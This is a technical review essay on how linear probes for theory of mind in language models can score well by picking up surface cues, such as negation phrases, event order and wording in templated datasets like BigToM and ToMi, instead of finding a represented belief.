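# Surface Cues and Dataset Confounds in Probing Language Models for Theory of Mind

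## What a belief probe is and how it can succeed without finding a belief

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists study it in children and animals, and in recent years researchers have asked whether large language models have it too. Some test a model's answers to questions about stories. Others look inside the model for a trace of what a character believes, usually with a probe, a small classifier that takes numbers from the model's internal workings and predicts, say, whether the character would accept a given statement. Such probes can score well, but a high score alone is weak evidence that the model represents the character's belief, because the probe may be relying on a word or a plot pattern that happens to go with the right answer in its dataset.

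This matters to anyone who has to judge what a model registers about people. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran probes on two-sided stories from the BigToM collection and took their results to indicate "the existence of internal representations of self and others' beliefs", a question they tied to the trustworthiness of AI systems. A developer might rely on a probe like theirs to check whether a model has registered a user's mistaken belief. If the probe responds to a turn of phrase instead, it may give a confident but wrong reading when a user words things differently.

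### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind dates from the 1980s. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for it? The right answer is the basket. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) explains that the correct answer depends on the character's belief rather than the state of the world, so a respondent who tracks only the marble says "the box" and fails.

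Sally would call the statement "The marble is in the basket" true, so its protagonist label is true. Its oracle label, the verdict of an all-seeing reader, is false because Anne has moved the marble. If Sally had watched Anne move it, both labels would be false. False-belief stories are useful to researchers because the two labels differ in them.

Language models now solve the classic false-belief task, but Sahin and colleagues point out that this does not show how they solve it. False-belief stories are common in training text, and a model could have memorised them or a template of their events. Sclar and colleagues searched for difficult stories, and on these the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell to 9%. This low score is also hard to interpret, because human adults sometimes fail altered versions of the task too. Researchers look inside models largely because answers alone, right or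 wrong, do not show how a model reached them.

### Activations and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called the activation and written *h* below. In the usual kind of language model, the activation at a position depends only on the text up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The activation at the word "basket" in the first sentence therefore cannot reflect what Anne does later. Only activations at the last token can reflect the whole text, so researchers commonly put the statement under test after the story and record the activation at the end. Zhu and colleagues did this with the outputs of single attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to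 another.

Their probe is a logistic regression. It estimates the probability that the label *Z* is true as

p(Z = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The product *w · h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A total above zero counts as "true". Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through the space of activations, with *w* as the direction at right angles to it. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss over *N* labelled examples,

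L = −(1/N) Σ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

which punishes confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

Researchers then score the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training, because accuracy on the training examples is almost uninformative. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", in an image-recognition network, with 100 training images for each. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, because when activations have far more dimensions than there are examples, some boundary nearly always separates the classes. On new images, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

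Held-out accuracy can show that a probe has overfitted to particular training stories, but not that it relies on a pattern running through the whole dataset, because the held-out stories usually come from the same template. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) expresses probing performance as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing dataset, and notes that the influence of the probing dataset had received little study.

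### How a cue stands in for a belief

Let *C* be a surface cue, some feature of the text that a reader could tick off without working out what anyone thinks. Suppose that *C* disagrees with the label *Z* in only a fraction δ of the stories, and that some linear function of the activation *h* gives the value of *C* with an error rate of at most ε. Now use that same function to predict *Z*. It can go wrong only where it misreads the cue or where the cue and the label disagree, so

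error on Z ≤ δ + ε.

If the cue fails in 5% of stories and the misreading rate is 2%, the probe is right about the character's belief at least 93% of the time. This bound holds whether or not the model represents *Z*. Held-out stories from the same source have about the same δ, so the probe scores about as well on them, and nothing in the loss steers training away from relying on the cue.

In one story from a toy dataset, for example, Ravi puts his keys in a drawer and Lena moves them to a shelf. The other stories change the names and objects, but each ends by saying that the owner either "sees" the move or "does not see" it. The statement under test always puts the object in its original place, as in "The keys are in the drawer".

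| Ending of the story | In the dataset? | Contains "does not see"? | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi sees Lena move the keys. | yes | no | false |
| Ravi does not see Lena move the keys. | yes | yes | true |
| Ravi is asleep in the next room. | no | no | true |
| Ravi does not see Lena move the keys, but she tells him. | no | yes | false |

In the dataset, the phrase *does not see* appears in exactly the stories where Ravi still thinks the keys are in the drawer, so a probe that detects either the phrase or the belief scores 100%. In two other stories, the one where Ravi is asleep and the one where Lena tells him the news, the phrase and the belief don't occur together, and a probe that relies on the phrase gets both wrong.

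A probe can rely on a correlated cue even when the model does represent the belief. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen under conditions that favour the probe: the activation divides cleanly into features that depend on the concept and features that do not, and the concept's own features already separate the classes perfectly. Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples (logistic regression drifts towards the same solution on separable data). If the other features also sort those nearest examples correctly, the probe gives them weight, because doing so moves the examples further from the boundary and widens the margin, even though accuracy is already 100%. A confounded dataset can therefore yield a direction *w* that blends belief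 with cue when the model tracks beliefs, as well as produce a high score when it tracks none.

The best illustration here of how much such correlations could contribute to a probe's score comes from image networks. After training a probe for "horse", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected pictures without horses that it had wrongly flagged, and used them as the positive examples for a second probe, whose training data contained no horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, which is about three quarters of the margin over chance. The two sets of probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, but this is weaker evidence because the second probe's positive examples came from the first probe's errors, so some resemblance is built in. The proportion for belief probes in language models could be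 higher or lower.

### Three claims behind one score

If a probe decodes Sally's belief with high accuracy, a reader might conclude that the text contains the answer, that the activations carry a cue to it, or that the model has computed Sally's mental state. These conclusions differ greatly in strength.

That the text contains the answer is true before anyone trains a probe. A well-made false-belief story settles what Sally thinks, so the label is a function of the text. It follows, less obviously, that the activations contain the answer as well. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about anything. A model computes its activations from the text, so they hold at most as much information about *Z* as the text does. If no two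 texts share the same activations, nothing gets lost on the way either, and

I(Z; activations) = I(Z; text),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Pimentel and colleagues had grammar in mind and used the activations at all positions, but the reasoning carries over to beliefs.

Their assumption that no two texts produce the same activations has since been proved, even for the last token alone. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts give different last-token activations in standard language models with probability one. They also found no collisions among about five billion pairs of prompts. The theorem already holds at random initialisation, so an untrained network "contains" Sally's belief, along with the rest of the story, in the same sense as a trained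 one. If a belief probe discovers anything, it must therefore be something other than the presence of this information.

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover some variable that agrees with the label on this dataset. This is a real finding about the model, since most properties of a text are not so easy to recover. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that probing research turn to this question of "ease of extraction". But the variable might be whether the text contains the phrase "does not see", rather than anyone's belief.

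The claim that the model has computed the mental state is a claim about which function of the text it computes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use multiplication as an analogy. A system can return the same products as people either by multiplying or by looking them up in a table, and a test that covers only the table's entries cannot show which method it uses. They similarly distinguish between matching people's answers about mental states and matching the computation behind those answers.

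Their second standard is stricter than a belief probe needs to meet, since a model could track beliefs reliably in a way that no human does. But the function must still give the right result when Ravi sleeps through the move, when he hears about it by telephone, and when he finds the drawer open and draws his own conclusion. It can hold across a wider or narrower range of cases, and no finite set of stories covers every way people come to believe things. Each new way that a probe handles without retraining leaves fewer cues that could explain its success.

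A probe could pass every such test and still detect a property in the model's activations that plays no part in producing its output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) raises this problem for probes in general.

### Confound or memorisation

Millière also warns that a probe may recover a property from "surface patterns, memorization, or other cues". Separating these sources is useful because they arise in different places and need different checks.

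A flexible enough probe can memorise which inputs went with which labels, whatever the labels mean. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the toy dataset, such a probe might memorise that stories about Ravi tend to be labelled "true" and stories about Maya "false", which would raise its test accuracy if the same characters appeared in the held-out stories. A simpler probe reduces the risk, and comparing performance on the real labels with performance on arbitrary ones, which gives a measure called selectivity, helps to gauge it. A stricter split of the data also helps. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, kept every word in the test set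 out of the training set, so a probe that had merely memorised words and their counts would fall to chance.

A confound, by contrast, is a weakness of the dataset. The phrase "does not see" appears in both the training and test stories even when they are split by name or object. Even the simplest linear probe can exploit it, and adding more stories from the same template only reinforces it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that linear probes may capture style instead of the concept when style is correlated with the labels in their training data. Arbitrary labels do not expose the problem either, because they remove the link between phrase and label that the probe was exploiting. To detect a confound, researchers have to measure how well the words in the stories predict the label on their own, or write stories, like the one about the sleeping Ravi, in which the cue does not match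 the belief.

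## How belief labels were decoded from BigToM stories, and which cues fix those labels

Two of the main experiments on belief probes used short stories from BigToM, a collection that GPT-4 wrote to a fixed template. The template makes it easy to label the stories and possible to work out exactly what a probe must detect to predict those labels.

### Stories from a causal template

Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM to test how well models answer questions about what people believe and do, and described it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They began with a list of variables and the causal links between them: a character wants something, perceives the state of an object and forms a belief about it, and then an event changes the object. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each variable. In their leading example, a barista called Noor wants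 to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk, and she fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Either Noor sees the swap, which makes it a true-belief story, or she does not see it and still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, which makes it a false-belief story.

BigToM contains 5,000 test items, made by writing 25 versions of each of 200 filled templates. In some versions, the reader predicts what the character will do or infers a belief from an action. Others replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. The probing results below come from the "forward belief" versions, in which the reader infers the belief from what the character saw.

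Noor's two stories share every sentence except the last, so nothing in the setting or the plot can distinguish the true belief from the false one. This is an advantage over collections of unrelated stories. Human raters judged the items comparable to tests written by experts, or better. Gandhi and colleagues counted a success on the false-belief version only if the model also got the true-belief version right, because a model that overlooks the swap will answer "oat milk" every time, which is correct in the false-belief version. They acknowledged that the items tend to have similar syntax and suggested asking a model to paraphrase them.

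### Four examples and two cues

Zhu and colleagues turned each story into probing data by adding a statement that names either the object's new state or its old one. Each story has two endings, and pairing each ending with each statement gives four examples.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains… | s | n | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | +1 | +1 | true | true |
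| yes | oat milk | +1 | −1 | false | false |
| no | almond milk | −1 | +1 | true | false |
| no | oat milk | −1 | −1 | false | true |

The two middle columns code the only facts that vary. The number *s* is +1 if the character sees the change and −1 if she doesn't, and *n* is +1 if the statement names the new state and −1 if it names the old one. If "true" counts as +1 and "false" as −1, then

oracle label = n,
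protagonist label = s × n.

These two lines, and what follows from them, are an analysis of the published design and not a finding that the experimenters report.

### The oracle label needs one cue

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model. Probes on many heads predicted the oracle label, in every part of the network except the first layers. The best probe averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. The researchers took this to reflect the model's own view of what is true in the story.

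Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, then extended the method to 12 models from two families, Llama-2 and Pythia, that differed in size and training. They trained one probe per layer on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Oracle accuracy rose to nearly 100%, generally within the first layers. Even Pythia-70m, with only 70 million parameters, reached 95%.

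That last figure is a reason to look for an easier way to decode the labels. When Bortoletto and colleagues gave the same small model BigToM's questions, it answered correctly in 41% of the true-belief stories. Guessing would give 50%, and the object's actual state is enough to determine the right answer. Either the model computes what is in the pitcher but doesn't use it to answer, or the probe has found a simpler cue.

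One candidate cue is the order of mention. A BigToM story describes the old state first and then the new one, and the closing sentence about what the character saw does not change that state. A statement is therefore true in the story's world if it matches the last state described. This rule holds in all 43 stories that Zhu and colleagues print (33 false-belief and 10 true-belief, from 41 templates), which are those where manipulating the activations changed Mistral-7B's answer. Matching the story's last words is not enough. The story of a mango farmer ends by saying that he does not see a monkey "eating the ripe mangoes", which resembles the outdated statement that the branch has ripe mangoes.

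The statement alone can also reveal the label. Gandhi and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for an event that moves the object to "another extreme state". Since the first state usually suits the character's plans, the new one is usually worse for the character, as when nets tear, flowers wilt or a fox steals the eggs. In 35 of the 41 templates, the new-state statement describes damage, loss, an obstacle or a change that something has caused. Seven of these statements name the event, as with an ocean "devoid of fish due to the volcanic eruption". The other six pairs of statements contain little or no clue to the label, for instance powdered sugar against flour, or a high tide at five in the morning against one at three. The oat-milk story, which all of these researchers use to explain BigToM, is one of the six, so it makes the dataset's statements look more neutral than they usually are.

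Someone who saw only the statements, judged those 35 pairs correctly and guessed on the other six would be right about 93% of the time, since (35 + 3)/41 ≈ 0.93. This figure is rough because these are stories on which manipulation changed the model's answer, not a random sample of BigToM, and because a simple classifier would miss some hints that a person would catch. Still, it is close to Pythia-70m's score. The larger models scored somewhat higher, which suggests that their activations also reflect a comparison between the statement and the story, though that comparison may involve only the last state the story mentions.

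BigToM includes stories that can distinguish these two routes. In the versions with an irrelevant event, the pitcher still holds oat milk at the end. The last-mentioned state is still the actual one, but a probe that responds to how bad a statement sounds would give wrong answers on these versions. The forward-belief pairs used for probing exclude them.

The oracle result is even stranger given the wording of the later experiment's statements. Zhu and colleagues used the bare statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", whereas the default prompt that Bortoletto and colleagues print has "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". If Noor missed the swap, the sentence "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains almond milk" is false, yet its oracle label is "true", because the label concerns the milk and not Noor. The probe therefore can't decode that label near-perfectly from a general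 signal in the model that the whole sentence is correct. It has to use the part about the milk, which is also where *n* is found.

### The protagonist label needs two cues at once

Most attention heads in Mistral-7B did no better than guessing on the protagonist label. Zhu and colleagues did find a small group in the middle layers with validation accuracy above 80%. Over 100 splits, the best head averaged 78.3%, and the ten best heads all sat in the same layer. (The reported confidence interval, 77.4% to 79.2%, is narrow because the splits reshuffle the same stories. It indicates little about how the probe would do on new ones.)

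Bortoletto and colleagues similarly found that accuracy was low in the early layers and rose in the intermediate ones. Llama-2-13B reached about 80%, while Pythia-12B, which is nearly the same size, reached about 60%. They attributed the gap to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on almost seven times as much text. Further training on instructions or human feedback raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but by very little for Llama-2-70B. They also ran controls with shuffled labels and with compressed activations, and varied the wording of the prompts.

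In one worked example in Zhu and colleagues' text, Noor believes the milk is almond milk when she does not see the swap, which appears to be the wrong way round. The table above follows their illustration, which agrees with the story.

The label table helps to explain why this label is so much harder. Neither cue predicts it alone. If Noor sees the swap, one of the two statements is true for her and the other is false, and the same goes if she misses it. Nor does it help to add the cues together. A linear rule would call a statement true whenever a·s + b·n + c is above zero, and to get all four rows of the table right it would have to satisfy

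a + b + c > 0,
a − b + c < 0,
−a + b + c < 0,
−a − b + c > 0.

Adding the first and last lines gives 2c > 0, and adding the middle two gives 2c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, so a linear rule gets at most three rows right. The rule s + n − 1 > 0 gets three right. It accepts a statement only if Noor saw the swap and the statement names the new state, so it wrongly rejects the last row, where she missed the swap and the statement names the old state.

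Logistic regression on the two cues does not get even that far, because its best fit gives every example a probability of one half. This is the fit with all weights at zero. The slope of the loss there depends on the average of the label times each input. The average of *s* × (*s* × *n*) is the average of *n*, which is zero over the four rows. The average of *n* × (*s* × *n*) is the average of *s*, also zero, and the label itself averages zero. The slope is therefore zero in every direction, and because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum.

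A rule that gets only three of the four rows right would score 75%, not far below the 78.3% scored by the best head in Mistral-7B. But such a rule would score 100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other, because all its errors would fall in one row. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief ones. This is strong evidence that the activations encode some combination of the two cues, and not just each cue separately.

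It is less surprising than it may sound that a network produces one. Any quantity *g* that depends only on *s* and *n* can be written as

g = α + βs + γn + δsn,

with four constants to match the four rows. If a network could only add, δ would be zero. Attention and the other steps inside a layer do more than add, so the last term can appear wherever the two cues meet, and a linear probe can isolate it once different parts of the activation contain it in different proportions. This takes some processing, because the sentence about what Noor saw and the statement about the milk come at different positions in the text. The early appearance of the oracle label and the later appearance of the protagonist label are what one would expect of a one-cue label and a two-cue label, whatever the cues are about.

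Zhu and colleagues also trained probes with a hidden layer of 256 units. Overall accuracy rose, which they took as a sign of more complex structure in some heads. For the protagonist label, the gain could instead come from the probe, because a hidden layer lets it multiply *s* and *n* itself. The linear probe can't do this, so it is more informative for this label.

A linear probe's success therefore shows more than that the phrase "does not see" can be detected in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model attributes a belief to Noor. A simple procedure gives the right protagonist label for all four examples without referring to what a person has seen or would conclude from it. The procedure checks whether the statement matches the last-mentioned state, then reverses the answer if the story's final sentence contains a negation. All 33 false-belief stories that Zhu and colleagues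 print have "does not" in the final sentence, and none of the 10 true-belief stories does. In most of the templates, the first step could even ignore the story and use only how bad the statement sounds.

Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence about what the heads respond to. They took a direction from a related probe and measured how strongly each word of a story influenced the activation along it. The influential words described the character's desire and first actions, the event that changes the object, and whether the character perceives that event. They fairly called these the key causal variables, and the result rules out a probe that depends only on an irrelevant detail of the setting. But the reversing procedure would use the same passages.

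Mistral-7B's answers don't fit well with the idea that it works out Noor's belief and uses it to answer. It got 95% of the true-belief questions right but only 33% of the false-belief ones, so it mostly answered with the actual state of the object. A combination of activations in its middle layers predicts the protagonist label, but it had little effect on the model's answers.

Another oddity is that probes on the early layers score below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and report the same problem when they reproduced the earlier experiment, whose code raises any score under 50% to 50%. With fewer than ten training iterations on one Llama-2 model, the probes performed at chance. The inequalities suggest why overfitting might push a probe below chance rather than just down to it. Suppose that three of Noor's four examples are in the training set and the fourth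 is in the test set. Any rule that adds up the cues and fits those three must get the fourth one wrong. A probe that had learned the details of individual stories would therefore be systematically wrong about the versions missing from its training set. This could only happen if the random split separated versions of the same story, so keeping them together would be an easy way to test this explanation.

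The gains from fine-tuning may also come from a stronger general signal for whether a sentence fits a text. Models trained to follow instructions get a lot of practice at giving answers that fit a text, which may strengthen this signal. With the wording "Noor believes…", the protagonist label is whether the sentence is correct according to the story, so the signal would raise accuracy on that label even if it were not specific to beliefs. Comparing fine-tuned and base models on the bare statements, where correctness and the protagonist label can differ, would help test this explanation.

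### Predicting whether a belief is true

Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict both labels at once, choosing among the four rows of the table. The best head averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. They took this to mean that the model can represent the two perspectives jointly, including whether the character and the all-seeing reader share the same belief.

In one respect, this task is easier than predicting the protagonist label alone, because a four-way linear probe can be right every time without any product of the cues. The probe can score each row by adding *s* and *n*, each multiplied by its sign in that row, and the correct row always scores highest. For an example from the last row, where both cues are −1, the last row scores 2, the first scores −2 and the other two score 0. The reported numbers are consistent with this account. Whenever the four-way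 probe picks the right row, it also has the right protagonist label, so it is right about the protagonist at least 79.0% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best probe trained for that label alone. Noor and the all-seeing reader agree exactly when she saw the swap, so *s* alone determines whether they agree.

*Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) focused mainly on this agreement. It adapted 76 trials from an experiment that had recorded single neurons in humans. The trials came in pairs, one with a true belief and one with a false belief, and both ended with the same question, such as where Charles will look for his wallet. The researchers averaged each model's activations over the words of the question and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the belief was true or false. Accuracy averaged 75% for models with at least 12 billion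 parameters and 67% for those with up to seven billion. The best model, Falcon-40b, reached 81%.

A probe of this kind can succeed without any information about what Charles believes. It only has to detect whether his belief matches the facts, and in BigToM the single cue *s* would determine that. Jamali and colleagues used more varied trials than BigToM's and took more precautions. They matched the number of words within each pair and kept both members of a pair on the same side of the split between training and test data, which avoids dividing near-identical stories with opposite labels between the two. When they gave the models the questions without the stories, 47% of the answers were right, so the questions alone did not reveal the answers.

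The most useful control was to scramble the words of each story and retrain the probes, which lowered decoding accuracy to an average of 55%. A scrambled story contains the same words as the original, so the probes can't have relied mainly on the presence of a word like "unaware". But scrambling also breaks up phrases. In one scrambled story, "wasn't" and "looking" end up far apart, so a probe that depended on the phrase "wasn't looking" would fail, as would one that depended on the character's state of mind. Scrambling also destroys the plot. In the false-belief story about Charles, his wallet falls from the counter to the floor, and in the true-belief story no one has touched it. A probe could tell the original versions apart by whether the wallet moved, without using any information about what Charles saw.

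## Cues in the wording, the plot and the order of events

The phrase "wasn't looking" is a cue in a story's wording, and whether the wallet moved is a cue in its plot. The order of events can be a cue too, because narrators usually describe an object's old place before its new one. Researchers have measured how strongly all three affect language models, but mostly through the models' answers and rarely with probes.

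A model's answers give only indirect evidence about which cues a probe uses. If changing one word shifts a model's answer, information about that word has reached the end of the text, where a probe could probably detect it. Whether the probe relies on it depends on the probe's training data. A word that appears equally often with both labels does not by itself help predict them. A cue may also predict the labels in a probing dataset without visibly affecting a model's answers. A cue that misleads a model's answers is therefore a possible confound for a probe, but only an experiment on the probe can show that it is an actual one.

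### Wording

English verbs for mental states carry information about the facts as well as about the person. "Sally knows that the marble is in the box" and "Sally doesn't know that the marble is in the box" both presuppose that the marble is there, so linguists call "know" factive. "Think" and "believe" are non-factive, since Sally can think the marble is in the basket whether or not it is. But "thinks" often suggests that she is wrong, because a speaker who agreed with her could have said "knows". Linguists call this an anti-presupposition.

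A probe could use these verbs as cues in any dataset whose writers used them naturally. If "knows" appears mostly in true-belief stories and "thinks" mostly in false-belief ones, the probe can predict whether the belief is true from the verb alone. Perception verbs such as "sees" and "watches" can be cues in the same way, as can their negations, such as the "does not" that ends BigToM's false-belief stories.

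Negation stops being a useful cue if every story contains it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, wrote stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and "Carol sees Anna but not Ben". The model then completes a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Every story has one "sees" and one "not", so the presence of either word doesn't predict the answer. A simple procedure can still find the answer by taking the name after "sees" and giving the colour that person used, but it has to connect several sentences, which a detector for one word can't do.

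#### How "thinks" shifts answers

The largest measurement of the verb effect comes from Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from five families released between 2023 and 2025. The passages came from an earlier experiment on GPT-3, which Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) described in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* In one of them, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. There are 12 such scenarios, each in 16 versions that combine four choices:

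- whether Sean is present when Anna moves the book;
- whether the last sentence says what he "thinks" or describes him looking for the book;
- which of the two locations the passage mentions first;
- which it mentions last.

The models didn't answer questions. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "box" and "basket" as the next word.

In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character knew about the move. The best models favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages and the average model in 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people who had passed attention checks. When the last sentence said "thinks" instead of "looks for", models tended to shift towards the object's original location, as if the character were mistaken. Larger models shifted more, and people shifted by an amount near the middle of the models' range. Trott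 and colleagues suggest that the shift could come from text in which "X thinks P" often appears when P is doubtful. If so, the shift is a reasonable reading of English, but it still causes errors when the character watched the move.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked the same effect through the training of the OLMo 2 models. Late in the first stage of training, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse at passages in which the character saw the move and the last sentence said "thinks". By the end of that stage, it performed above chance on false-belief passages with "thinks" and below chance on those without it, so some of its apparent skill with false beliefs came from the verb. Later training on instructions and preferences considerably improved its performance on false-belief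 passages without "thinks".

They also changed the last sentence to ask about the character who had moved the object, and who can't be wrong about where it is. The model's answers still shifted with the verb, and also with whether the *other* character had seen the move. This looks like a general signal that someone in the story is mistaken, not firmly linked to that character. A probe trained only on questions about the main character could score well by using such a signal, but questions about the character who moved the object would reveal this.

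A probe trained on all 192 passages from Trott and colleagues' GPT-3 study couldn't learn whether a belief is true from the choice between "thinks" and "looks for" alone, since each appears equally often with true and false beliefs. But not every phrase is balanced. In the pair of passages that the paper prints, Sean goes to the kitchen in both versions, so his leaving isn't a cue. The true-belief version, however, says that he "watches" Anna, and the false-belief version includes "While he is away". A probe for whether Sean's belief is true could rely on either phrase.

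#### A perfect score from the first layer

Wording is an obvious possible explanation for the accuracy of a probe that Steele and colleagues trained. Each of their texts has one sentence about a belief and one about reality, in random order, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The probe uses the activation at a colour word to predict which of the two sentences the colour belongs to. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 1.000 at every layer from 1 to 28. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

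The difference in wording would be enough to produce this score. In the example, "believes" comes four words before one colour and "reality" comes four words before the other. A model starts with the same vector for "blue" in either sentence, and attention then mixes in information from the words before it. Suppose one attention head gives the weight *a* to "believes" and the weight *r* to "reality", and a probe can recover the sign of *a* − *r*. For a colour in the first sentence, only one of the two words has appeared, so the sign is automatically correct. For a colour in the second sentence, both have appeared, and the sign is correct as long as the head gives more weight to the nearer one. Heads that favour nearby words are common, and one layer of attention is enough.

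The experiment did not test this explanation, which is an inference from its design, but it fits the layers at which accuracy rises. A perfect score from layer 1 suggests a simple operation, whereas accuracy on BigToM's protagonist label, which requires two cues, rose only in the middle layers. Because the sentence order is random, the probe can't succeed by distinguishing the first colour mentioned from the second.

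Steele and colleagues report the score to qualify another finding, not as proof that the model tracks what Anna believes. They found that the component storing the colour affects answers about both belief and reality. The colour words do carry information about which sentence they are in, but that component doesn't select the answer.

The researchers call the part that selects the believed colour a router. It is a small set of directions in the activation at the end of a query such as "Anna thinks the cup is". When they replace this part with its counterpart from a text about another belief, the model switches from the real colour to the one Anna believes the cup to be. A router they found using "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", which is the study's best evidence that the router does not merely detect a particular word.

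However, the three expressions are all non-factive, and all stand between a name and a statement about the cup. A component that responded to any phrase of this kind would pass, and the test doesn't show what would happen in a story without one. The test also covered only the router in one model, not the probe on the colour words, so the simpler explanation could still account for the probe's perfect score.

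### Plot

A template fixes which events can happen in a story, so one or two events often determine what a character believes throughout a dataset. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early dataset of this kind. A small grammar generated its stories from sentences such as "Sally exited the kitchen", and in each episode Anne moves milk from one container to another. The containers are transparent, so anyone who walks in sees where the milk is. The dataset also includes questions about second-order beliefs, or one character's beliefs about what another believes.

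| Type of story | Does Sally leave before the move? | Does she return? | Sentences in the printed example | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | no | – | 4 | new place | new place |
| False belief | yes | no | 5 | old place | old place |
| Second-order false belief | yes | yes, after Anne has gone | 7 | new place | old place |

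In this dataset, the question about Anne's view of Sally is easier to answer by a shortcut than the question about Sally herself, although it is psychologically more complicated and children learn to answer such questions later. Its answer is the old place whenever Sally ever leaves or, judging by the printed examples, whenever the story has more than four sentences. The question about Sally herself requires two cues, "leaves" and "returns". If each is coded as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, the answer is the old place exactly when leaves − returns = 1. A linear probe can compute this difference, whereas BigToM's protagonist label requires a product.

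Leaving and returning are relevant because they explain why Sally believes what she does. They are a confound because these stories give no other reasons for a character's belief. For example, nobody stays in the kitchen with her back turned, or leaves and gets a phone call about the milk.

Years before today's language models, Nematzadeh and colleagues trained several small neural networks on 10,000 examples. One type, the memory network, typically answered the question about Anne's view correctly but often failed the one about Sally in the two kinds of false-belief story. The researchers suspected that the network had trouble because the right answer about Sally differs between the two kinds. To test this, they deliberately made the answers about Sally wrong in the second-order stories, so that both kinds had the same answer. Median accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The network's accuracy evidently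 depended on how the answers corresponded to the types of story, and it learned wrong answers about Sally more easily than the right ones.

Nematzadeh and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences at test time. On the simpler version of the dataset, with one episode per story, the best networks of all four types had scored 100%. With a 10% chance of an irrelevant sentence before each original one, they scored between 88% and 96%. The researchers concluded that none of the networks used the meaning of the sentences. That seems too strong, since a network that was never trained on irrelevant sentences might make errors because they are unfamiliar, even if it handled the other sentences properly.

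In 2019, Le, Boureau and Nickel showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* that networks could exploit regularities in the earlier stories. They released a replacement called ToMi, which adds distracting sentences and varies the order of events. ToMi's stories are still built from templates, and it became one of the standard tests for language models.

#### An audit of eight datasets

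Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for remaining shortcuts in ToMi and seven other datasets. They showed a language model a small labelled sample from each and asked it to propose rules that might predict the answers. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other examples. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They separately checked for simple features of the text, such as the length of an answer option, that correlated with the correct answers. Four of the eight datasets failed the audit.

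| Dataset | Rule | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, templated stories with nested beliefs | Name the object's location when the outermost character left | 95% overall, 99% for the deepest nesting |
| ExploreToM, stories from an adversarial search | Name the only or most prominent room; for containers, name the last one mentioned | 98% for rooms, 72% for containers |
| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the final container; for "beginning", name the first | 100% and 98% |
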